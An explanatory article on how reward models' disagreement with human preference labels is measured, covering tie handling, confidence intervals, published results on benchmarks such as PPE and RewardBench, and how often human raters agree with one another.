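# Estimating Reward Model Error Rates Against Human Preference Labels

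## What is a reward model, and what counts as an error?

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs to predict how much people would prefer them. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Training involves far more outputs than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead, and its errors affect training as if they were human preferences. Developers therefore check its choices against human ones on a sample. Most published evaluations report accuracy, the share of comparisons that the reward model ranks as people did, and the error rate is the remaining share.

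### From preference labels to a trained policy

The basic unit is a pair of outputs for the same prompt. A human rater reads both and says which is better, and that judgment is the preference label. Procedures for collecting labels differ. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose between outputs from two variants of the model, and graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The public website Chatbot Arena collects labels from its users, who vote between the answers of two anonymous models and may also declare a tie.

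The reward model is usually a language model in its own right, except that it puts out a single number where an ordinary language model would predict the next word. To fit that number to the labels, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. Call the two outputs A and B and their scores r(A) and r(B). The gap between the scores, m = r(A) − r(B), is the margin. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

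P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The margin is 1.2 and exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, so the probability that a label favours A is about 1/1.30, or 0.77. Under this model, about 77 labels in 100 would favour A. If the scores were equal, the probability would be one half.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.77, about 0.26. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.23, about 1.46, and the next adjustment lowers A's score relative to B's. The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to the score of every output for a given prompt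 leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, which is one reason to test reward models on pairs.

The language model that learns from these scores is called the policy. In the simplest use of a reward model, which *GRAM* (2025) lists alongside training, the policy's parameters do not change. The policy generates several outputs and the reward model picks the best. In RLHF proper, the policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, and a coefficient β sets the size of that penalty. Zhao derives the best possible policy under this trade-off. For two outputs A and B to the same prompt, training to that policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(m/β), where m is the margin. With a margin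 of 1.2 and β = 0.5, A becomes about 11 times likelier relative to B than it was before. If people prefer B, training has made the output they like less likelier by that same factor.

### Disagreement rate and true error rate

The sign of the margin shows which output the reward model prefers. Write the label as +1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. The disagreement rate is the probability, for a pair drawn at random from some population of pairs, that the two contradict each other:

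disagreement rate = P(sign of m ≠ label).

An accuracy of 73% means a disagreement rate of 27%. This rate does not depend on the margin, so a miss by 0.01 counts the same as a miss by 5.

The true error rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the correct preference, rather than with the label. It equals one minus accuracy as defined in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measures accuracy against a "ground truth reward" that encodes what people want and that nobody can inspect. Labels can differ from the correct preference. Raters work under time pressure and written instructions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Some disagreements are therefore the rater's mistakes, and on some pairs the rater and the reward model agree because both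 are mistaken. The true error rate may be lower or higher than the disagreement rate.

Ties need a separate rule, because raters often see no difference. *TODO* (2024) reports ties in 29.4% of comparisons in one public Chatbot Arena dataset. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of chat models with at least 200 decisive votes each, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. The most common treatment is to drop ties, as Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) do in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* when they score reward models against Chatbot Arena votes.

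The treatment of ties can change the measured error rate by more than the difference between two competing reward models. Suppose raters see 500 pairs and call 100 of them ties, and the reward model contradicts 108 of the other 400 labels. Dropping the ties gives 27%. Counting each tie as half a disagreement gives 158 in 500, or 31.6%, and counting every tie against the reward model gives 41.6%. If raters are not allowed to call ties, the ties still affect the rate but can't be identified in the labels. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters who must choose between equally good responses do so at random. If they do, any reward model will contradict about half of those labels, and the expected rate is again 31.6%.

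Dropping ties also means that a reward model gets no credit for recognising that two outputs are equally good. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, encountered this problem in machine translation, where expert scores tied on 53% of the English–German pairs. They give credit for correctly predicted ties. They also choose a threshold below which a gap counts as a tie, because finely graded scores almost never coincide exactly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, has a separate part for prompts with several correct answers. On these prompts, a reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. For an ordinary disagreement rate, the simplest approach is to use only decisive labels and report the share of ties alongside the rate.

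### Which pairs, whose judgement, what weight

The same reward model can have different disagreement rates depending on the set of pairs, the reference and the weighting.

A reward model's error rate varies considerably with the prompts. Besides using the votes, Frick and colleagues built pairs from questions with checkable answers, each pair holding one correct and one incorrect output from the same language model. The reward model Athene-RM-70B picked the incorrect output in 21% of pairs from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 41% of pairs from GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

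The difference in quality between the two outputs matters even more. *Llama 2* reports error rates by the strength of the rater's preference, using one reward model and one labelling procedure. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model contradicted 5.7% of the labels graded "significantly better" and 44.7% of those graded "negligibly better" or "unsure", which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A tester who compares a strong model's outputs with a weak one's will probably collect many clear-cut pairs and report a low error rate. Two outputs from the same policy tend to be closer in quality. During RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other pairs may therefore be misleading.

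What counts as an error also depends on whose judgement the reward model should match. If 70% of raters prefer A in a given pair and the reward model does too, it will disagree with a randomly chosen rater 30% of the time but always agree with the majority. The choice of raters matters as well as their number. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models disagreed with labellers whose judgements had gone into the training 27.6% of the time, and with the group left out 30.4% of the time.

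Statistics cannot determine which reference is right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the choice depends on the raters' role. If raters stand in for the developers, the developers' own labels are the standard, and a rater who disagrees with them has made an error. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers selected contractors partly for agreement with their own judgements. If raters supply evidence about a matter of fact, such as whether an answer is true, experts or a majority make a better reference than one layperson. If they supply evidence about what a community prefers, a 60–40 split is the result to record, and reducing it to a majority vote loses that information. In Coyne's remaining case, a representative group has the authority to decide, and experts cannot overrule it.

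The "correct preference" in the true error rate depends on this choice. For many tasks, the most natural candidate is the judgement people would reach on reflection, with time to read both outputs and the knowledge to check them. Nobody can collect that judgement directly, but careful expert review comes closer to it than a quick vote. If informed people would still disagree after reflection, the pair may have no correct preference, in which case its true error rate is undefined unless someone has the standing to decide which output is better.

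Weighting is the choice that evaluators least often state. A plain disagreement rate counts all pairs equally. A weighted rate is the total weight of the pairs in disagreement divided by the total weight of all pairs. Meta's safety reward model has a plain rate of 35.5%. Giving the four grades of preference strength equal weight, however many pairs each contains, lowers the rate to 27.1%. Weighting the grades 4, 3, 2 and 1, from clearest to faintest, lowers it to 20.7%. One argument for giving clearer pairs more weight is that, as *Llama 2* claims, accuracy on them matters most for improving the policy.

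Strength of preference is still an imperfect guide to harm. In Meta's safety data, only 18% of pairs have a safe preferred output and an unsafe rejected one. A reward model that failed on exactly those pairs would have the same plain disagreement rate as one that failed equally often but only where both outputs were safe, though I would not want to train any model with the first.

### A first estimate from 400 pairs

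Suppose a developer has settled these choices, draws 400 pairs at random, obtains one decisive label for each and finds 108 disagreements. The developer's estimate of the error rate in the whole population of pairs is 108/400, or 27%. Another random draw of 400 might have produced 101 disagreements, or 117. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, treats every evaluation score as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity.

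The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one such draw to the next. For a proportion p from n independent pairs it is approximately

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.27 × 0.73/400) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points, which is about nine disagreements in 400. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here that is plus or minus 4.4 points, from 22.6% to 31.4%. The 95% refers to the procedure: if the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the population's disagreement rate. A rival reward model with an estimate of 25% on a separate sample of the same size would not be clearly better.

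The formula is an approximation that fails when disagreements are very rare. With none in 400, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the reward model were known to be perfect. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. For 108 disagreements in 400, it runs from 22.9% to 31.6%, almost the same as the formula's interval.

The more dangerous assumption is that the pairs are independent. If raters rank nine outputs per prompt, 400 pairs can come from as few as 12 prompts, and a reward model that misinterprets one prompt may get many of its 36 pairs wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating results from the same prompt as related. *evalci* reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones in language model evaluations that sample the same item repeatedly. A factor of three would widen a margin of error of 4.4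 points to about 13. Many evaluations give no interval, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out to correct.

Even a correct interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the true error rate could lie well outside the interval, even if labelling 40,000 pairs narrowed it to less than half a percentage point on either side of the disagreement rate.

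## How often do reward models disagree with human raters?

Most published reward models disagree with 20% to 40% of human preference labels. A few do better on narrow tasks, and some do barely better than guessing.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

The usual reference point is Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test set that Frick and colleagues released in October 2024. It contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where 6,120 people voted on answers from 20 chat models. The prompts span more than 121 languages, though over half are in English. Frick and colleagues chose popular, strong models already trained with RLHF because they expected the answers to be harder for reward models to judge. They exclude ties when calculating accuracy.

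At release, Athene-RM-70B had the lowest disagreement rate among the reward models, at 33.4%. The smaller Athene-RM-8B had a rate of 35.4%, and Starling-RM-34B had 37.1%. An ensemble of machine judges did slightly better, at 31.4%. Even if ties made up 30% of the votes, the sampling error on each figure would be less than one percentage point either way, so the two-point gap between Athene-RM-70B and the ensemble is probably real.

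Athene-RM-70B contradicted 33.4% of the votes but still ranked the 20 chat models in nearly the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical. Each chat model appears in about 1,600 pairs, enough for random disagreements to mostly cancel, whether they come from a careless vote or a misjudged output, although a consistent bias towards one model's answers would remain. Some of the 33.4% is therefore noise, including votes that no reward model could have predicted because voters contradict one another.

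The disagreement rate fell sharply in 2025. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs, which human annotators and language models had together selected from a pool of 40 million. The smallest model disagreed with 34.7% of the PPE votes, and the version built on Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 22.7%. An experimental variant, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, disagreed with 20.2%. The earlier open reward models in the main comparison, including two with 70 billion parameters, had rates between 35.8% and 40.8%.

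The disagreement rate depended on the base model. The Skywork version built on Qwen3-8B disagreed with 29.4% of the votes, 6.7 percentage points more than the Llama version, which is the same size and was trained on the same data. With this many pairs, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

Error rates have not kept falling in results from the second half of 2026. In September, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built on the frozen network of FsfairX, an older reward model, and replaced the layer that produces a single score with a small diffusion model that produces a distribution of scores. Their two versions disagreed with 37.5% and 37.0% of the PPE votes, which is not clearly different from FsfairX's 36.9%. On RMB, another reward model benchmark, the new design reduced errors from 29.8% to about 22%. The lowest rate on the PPE votes in their comparison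 is still the 29.4% of the 2025 Skywork model.

The low Skywork figures call for caution because test pairs may have leaked into the training data. PPE has been public since 2024, Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is possible, and Liu and colleagues drew their pool from more than 40 public sources. Leakage would make a reward model look better on these votes than on new ones. Testing it on other votes would show whether this happened.

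### Newer and smaller test sets

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test of the Qwen3-8B version. Its method for ranking chat models relies partly on reward model scores, so the researchers needed to know how closely those scores match human votes. They tested the public Skywork model and an internal model from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, on the same Chatbot Arena pairs in four domains, excluding ties. Arena's model has 32 billion parameters, and the company trained it on more than five million human preferences.

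The table gives the disagreement rates that follow from their accuracies, with 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Domain | Pairs | Arena's internal model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 12.5% ± 5.9 | 29.2% ± 8.1 |
| Everyday queries | 376 | 25.8% ± 4.4 | 40.4% ± 5.0 |
| Coding | 195 | 26.1% ± 6.2 | 42.7% ± 6.9 |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 28.5% ± 6.3 | 34.5% ± 6.6 |

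In mathematics, the Skywork model disagreed with human raters on 35 of 120 pairs, an accuracy of 70.8%. The interval for its disagreement rate runs from about 21% to 37%. In coding, the upper end of that interval is 49.6%, just below the 50% expected from guessing.

The 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The internal model leads by 16.7 ± 10.1 points in mathematics, 16.6 ± 9.3 in coding and 14.6 ± 6.6 on everyday queries, and all three intervals exclude zero. Its lead of 6.0 ± 9.1 points on other expert topics could be chance. This calculation treats the two samples as independent, although both models judged the same pairs. Counting only the pairs on which exactly one model was wrong would usually give a narrower interval and might show whether the lead on other expert topics is more than chance.

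The internal model was trained on human preferences collected by the company that runs the test site, so its training labels probably include many from the same kind of voter. The intervals don't reflect this advantage. A developer with a different group of raters should not expect 12.5% in mathematics.

Over all 891 pairs, the Skywork model disagreed with about 38.1% of the votes, plus or minus 3.2 points, compared with 29.4% on PPE. A developer who relied on the PPE figure would have underestimated disagreement on these pairs by nearly nine points. The gap could be due to harder prompts, since three of the four domains draw on a collection of expert questions, to newer chat models, or to an overlap between PPE and the reward model's training data. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

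Labels from other groups of people give similar rates. In *Judging in Latent Space* (October 2026), Yuan, Liang and colleagues tested generative reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels collected by Nvidia. These models compare two outputs directly, usually after writing out an assessment, instead of scoring each output separately. Their disagreement with the human labels ranged from 30.0% to 39.5%. The lowest rate was for a model that applies a written list of criteria and takes the majority of five verdicts, and the highest was for JudgeLRM-7B. Yuan and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a model could not gain by favouring whichever output came first.

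*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Each comparison shows two ways an AI agent with access to private information might carry out a task, such as sending a message. Three to five people judged each of the 200 test comparisons. The best of three reward models disagreed with the human verdict on 17.0% of them (± 5.2 points), and the other two each disagreed on 23.0% (± 5.8 points). The six-point difference has a margin of error of ± 7.8 points, so it could be due to chance.

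In PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues count a tie as a third possible verdict, so a reward model that names a winner where people saw none has made an error. This makes the test stricter than one without ties. But their filtering makes it easier, because they kept a pair only if all three of their machine judges agreed that at least one output leaked sensitive information and most of them favoured the same output. This removed many close calls before any person saw them. The 17.0% is therefore a rate for fairly clear-cut privacy cases, after training on labels of the same kind. Before that training, the same three language models disagreed with people on 48% to 57% of the comparisons.

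A generative reward model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) disagreed with only 21% of the labels on held-out pairs of stories from the LitBench dataset, even though taste in creative writing varies widely. The labels come from readers' votes, which combine many opinions and are therefore less erratic than one person's choice.

For image reward models, the disagreement rate depends heavily on whose labels are in the test. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares reward models on two sets of human preferences between generated pictures. The first is HPDv3, a test set of 14,400 judgements that the developers of the reward model HPSv3 released with it. HPSv3 disagreed with 23.1% of these labels, while UnifiedReward-Thinking disagreed with 31.9%. On the second, the text-to-image part of MM-RewardBench2, HPSv3 had the higher rate, at 39.8% compared with 34.0%.

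A reward model can disagree with human raters even on the labels used to train it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. After training on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, the model still disagreed with 26% of the labels. The abstract reports this figure for the parts of the data where a machine labeller disagreed with people, but the definition and results in the body apply it to all 160,800 pairs. Because the model was trained on these labels, its disagreement rate on new pairs from the same raters would probably be higher.

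Revel and colleagues also compared the model with an earlier version that had not been trained on the dataset. The earlier version contradicted 43% of the labels. Training switched the model from disagreeing to agreeing with the label on 26% of the pairs and from agreeing to disagreeing on 8%. Both versions agreed with the label on 48% of the pairs and disagreed with it on 18%.

### Where disagreement concentrates

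In SEAL, Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a machine labeller. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Many of the human labels in the second group may be mistakes. The two models might also share a bias that people lack, and their agreement cannot rule that out.

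In DualEval, the internal model's disagreement rate is 13 to 16 points lower in mathematics than in each of the other three domains, and all three differences exceed their margins of error. A likely reason is that many mathematical questions have an answer that both the voter and the reward model can recognise as right. The internal model's rates for coding, everyday queries and other expert topics are too close to rank. The Skywork model also had its lowest rate in mathematics, but the gap between mathematics and coding is 13.5 ± 10.7 points. That interval only narrowly excludes zero, which is weak evidence when four domains allow six comparisons.

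Closeness of the outputs has a larger effect, as Meta's *Llama 2* figures showed. A reward model can partly identify close pairs without any human help. Wang and colleagues used the spread of their model's scores to estimate how likely it was to have picked the wrong output, and then discarded the least certain 30% of RMB's pairs. On the helpfulness pairs, disagreement with the benchmark's labels fell from 19.2% to 11.9%. It follows that the rate among the discarded pairs was

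(19.2 − 0.7 × 11.9)/0.3 ≈ 36%,

or about three times the rate among the rest. The same arithmetic gives about 37% for the discarded harmlessness pairs, against 21.5% for the ones kept.

Style can mislead a reward model when it favours the worse answer. RM-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies how elaborately each is written. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters made errors on 11.1% of pairs when style favoured the correct answer and on 57.9%, worse than chance, when it favoured the incorrect one. For the best of the 2025 Skywork models, the error rate rose only from 2.4% to 6.5%, so the weakness is not inherent in reward models.

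SEAL reports a similar pattern for human labels. The reward model was more likely to contradict the label when people had rejected an output with attractive qualities such as eloquence or a positive tone. Disagreement increased when Revel and colleagues had texts rewritten to sound more positive.

Length can also make disagreement rates misleading. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that ranks answers by length alone. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it chose the correct one 46% of the time on average, and only 31% of the time on a set of programming problems. If human voters also like long or polished answers, a reward model that favors those answers will disagree with the voters less often while its true error rate rises.

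A reward model can also score well by recognising which system produced an output. *IsoVRBench* (October 2026) examines benchmarks of human preferences between generated videos. A simple predictor, given only the identities of the two systems that made the clips, matched between 74.1% and 78.2% of the labels. VideoReward, a trained reward model, did worse than this predictor on every benchmark. A disagreement rate of 25% on such pairs may therefore be no evidence that a reward model can judge two clips from the same system, as it must in training.

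### Benchmarks without human preference labels

Many reward model benchmarks don't take their labels from human preferences. For example, PPE uses correctness to label pairs whose answers can be checked. Frick and colleagues took the problems from five existing benchmarks, sampled 32 answers to each from the same chat model, and assumed that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

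That assumption is reasonable, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often reward models disagree with human raters. An answer checker tests only whether the answer is right. A person also cares whether it is clear, complete and suitably brief, and may not notice that it is wrong. Because each pair has exactly one correct answer, the test leaves out the many cases where both outputs are right and one is better explained. Frick and colleagues also discarded most problems that the chat model solved almost always or almost never.

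Results on the two parts of PPE can differ widely for this reason. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the incorrect program higher in 56% of the coding pairs, but it disagreed with only about 38% of the human votes. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did better than InternLM2-7B-Reward on the checked answers and worse on the votes. A developer training a model to solve mathematics problems has good reason to care more about the checked pairs, but those pairs can't be used to estimate how often the reward model departs from what people prefer.

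When another model supplies the labels, its disagreements with people affect the measured error rate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* first found that its main evaluator disagreed with readers' votes 21% of the time, then used that evaluator to label a new dataset and trained smaller models to match it. One with 4 billion parameters disagreed with 16.8% of the evaluator's labels.

Suppose the evaluator's 21% also held on the new pairs, which *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* is careful not to claim. With only two possible choices, the small model disagrees with people whenever exactly one of the two links fails. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, that happens with probability

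0.168 × 0.79 + 0.832 × 0.21 ≈ 0.31.

Without the assumption of independence, the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. It would be near the bottom of that range if the small model disagreed with the evaluator mostly where the evaluator disagreed with people, and near the top if the two sets of disagreements never overlapped. A developer can't determine from the 16.8% alone how much they overlap.

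The gap between benchmark scores and agreement with human raters is widest on RewardBench, which was for some time the standard test of reward models. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% on RewardBench and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, they disagreed with 35.8% and 37.6% of the PPE votes, about seven times their error rates on RewardBench. GPT-4o, used as a judge, had a higher error rate on RewardBench (13.3%) but disagreed with fewer of the votes (32.3%) than either model.

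The main explanation is the kind of pairs being compared rather than careless labelling, since people checked RewardBench's labels by hand. As Frick and colleagues describe it, RewardBench includes working programs paired with buggy versions, requests that a model should refuse, and examples written to mislead a judge. In most of these pairs, one output is better by design, and a careful reader would rarely hesitate. Arena voters choose between two competent answers to their own question, and the answers are often close in quality.

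A different mix of pairs is enough to produce a gap this large. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 2% of clear-cut pairs and 35% of close ones. Its error rate would be 5.3% on a test where 90% of pairs are clear-cut and 31.7% on a test where 90% are close.

Among reward models that already score well on RewardBench, a higher score does not reliably predict better performance on other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently outperform those scoring about 80% on seven newer benchmarks. Of the 20 highest-scoring models, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. In Yuan and colleagues' results from October 2026, JudgeLRM-7B had the second-lowest error rate among the models they tested on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, at 6.8%, but the highest disagreement rate on HelpSteer3.

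A reward model can score well on a harder benchmark and still often disagree with human raters. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7% on RewardBench 2, which replaced the original RewardBench with more difficult tasks. That score is near the top of Wang and colleagues' comparison, but the model disagreed with people on 47.7% of the PPE votes.

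## How noisy are the human labels themselves?

Even a perfect reward model would fail to match some human labels, because raters disagree with one another. InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted 27.6% of their own raters' labels, and those raters disagreed with each other on 27.4% of pairs. Whether the reward models could have done much better depends on why the raters disagreed and how their disagreements were distributed across pairs.

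### Slips, tastes and shared errors

A rater can misread an output, click the wrong button or lose concentration late in a session. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, attribute such disagreement to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes by raters or administrators. Collecting more labels per pair reduces the effect of these slips. If each rater slips independently on 10% of pairs, two raters agree on 82% of pairs, and a majority vote of three raters is wrong on 2.8%.

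Raters can also want different things, as when one prefers a short answer and another wants to see the reasoning. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, while deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own beliefs and experience. On subjective tasks, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the split between raters but does not remove it.

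Errors that raters share are harder to find because they increase agreement. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Two people choosing between those two pairs at odds of four to one would agree 68% of the time, even though the pairs are identical. Randomizing the order of outputs turns position bias into noise, but it doesn't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because that preference doesn't depend on position.

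Strict instructions can also produce misleading agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell how a research team defined television violence in such detail that its raters agreed closely, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Rater agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters independently choose the same output. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs as follows.

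| | Second rater chose A | Second rater chose B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater chose A | 40 | 16 |
| First rater chose B | 12 | 32 |

They agree on 72 pairs, but two people who guessed would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each chose A at their overall rate but ignored what was in the pair. The first rater chose A on 56% of pairs and the second on 52%, so chance agreement is 0.56 × 0.52 + 0.44 × 0.48, or about 0.50. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement. When raters choose each of two options about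 half the time, kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one, so those thresholds correspond to raw agreement of about 80% and 90%.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be close to zero even when annotators almost always agree, if one answer dominates. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements but had a kappa of −0.010. Nearly all the judgements fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. The labels therefore gave no evidence that the annotators could agree on the exceptions.

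The same effect can make kappa depend on how a developer records the labels. Suppose every pair sets a strong model against a weak one, and each of two raters independently picks the strong model's output 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of pairs. If the developer records each choice as "strong" or "weak", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the developer records "left" or "right", with the outputs placed at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more than chance on which pairs the weak model wins, while the kappa of 0.64 reflects that they usually pick the same output.

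A correction for chance is most useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of options. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four possible answers. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, only two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. Two annotators picked at random from the three would agree on 39.2 + 52.5/3 = 56.7% of items. Uniform guessing among four answers would produce 25% agreement, so the corrected agreement is (0.567 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.42, about the same as for 71% agreement between two options.

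Kraus and Kroll advise evaluators to report a chance-corrected statistic instead of percentage agreement. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for more than two raters who all label every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when raters label different items. Anyone judging a reward model also needs the raw percentage agreement, because only that is on the same scale as the model's disagreement rate.

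### Measured agreement

The early RLHF projects reported agreement rates between 60% and 80%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues compared this with 73% among researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, Wu cites agreement of about 63% between the company's researchers and the hired raters.

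Better-qualified raters still disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected labels on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts labeled each pair, drawn from a pool of 16 who all had at least a master's degree. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

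For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three raters, all with doctorates or in doctoral programmes, rank such reports independently. Initial agreement was 63%. It rose to about 85% after the raters discussed their differences, which settled about three-fifths of the initial disagreements. Some of those were probably slips, such as a flaw that one rater had missed, though a rater may also have given way to a more insistent colleague. The 63% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, because about half the items required ranking three or four reports, and there are 24 ways to rank four. The researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved, which makes the finished benchmark easier than the material it came from.

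Agreement can be much lower when the outputs are similar. For *IsoVRBench*, raters compared clips from three versions of a video generator that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Across 240 comparisons, each labelled in three separate passes, agreement between passes averaged 59.4%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18. But when the researchers deliberately degraded one clip, human raters identified the intended winner in 347 of 360 pairs, and they correctly called a tie on all 64 pairs of identical clips.

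Passes agreed only 59.4% of the time, mostly because they followed different rankings, each applied consistently, rather than because raters were careless. Each pass compared all three clips for a prompt, so it could produce a cycle, with the first clip beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. If everyone had the same ranking in mind and slipped with probability e on each comparison, two passes would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and a cycle would occur with probability e(1 − e). The 40.6% disagreement rate would then imply cycles for about 20% of prompts, but they appeared for only 2.1%. These figures don't show whether the rankings differed between people or changed within the same person from one pass to another.

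### Experts who disagree on principle

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating AI responses. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, each used eight five-point scales to rate 360 responses to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, below a common minimum of 0.40 for reliability. Ratings diverged more on responses about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention deficit disorder.

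Reliability was lowest on whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, meaning agreement was worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a second psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the first explained that a high mark required the response to state outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

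These numbers overstate how often the psychiatrists would disagree about pairs. A rater who marks everything two points lower than a colleague still ranks the responses in the same order, but both statistics penalise the difference in level. Differences in level can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because one psychiatrist's marks for empathy and for clear limits had a correlation of 0.90, while another's had a correlation of 0.05. These experts could well disagree every time they had to choose between a warm response without a disclaimer and a cooler one with it. With only three psychiatrists, the study can establish that such differences exist, but it can't estimate how common each view is in the profession.

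### People who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu tested how firmly raters hold their preferences by adapting a method psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, Wu showed participants their selected response on a new page and asked for a written justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading identifying it as the participant's choice.

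Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and did not notice the other 182 (91%, 95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. In 42 of the unnoticed swaps, participants justified their choice by praising features found only in the response they had rejected. In 69 others, they described the response they had actually chosen, so they still remembered something about the choice. The remaining 71 justifications were too vague to attribute to either response.

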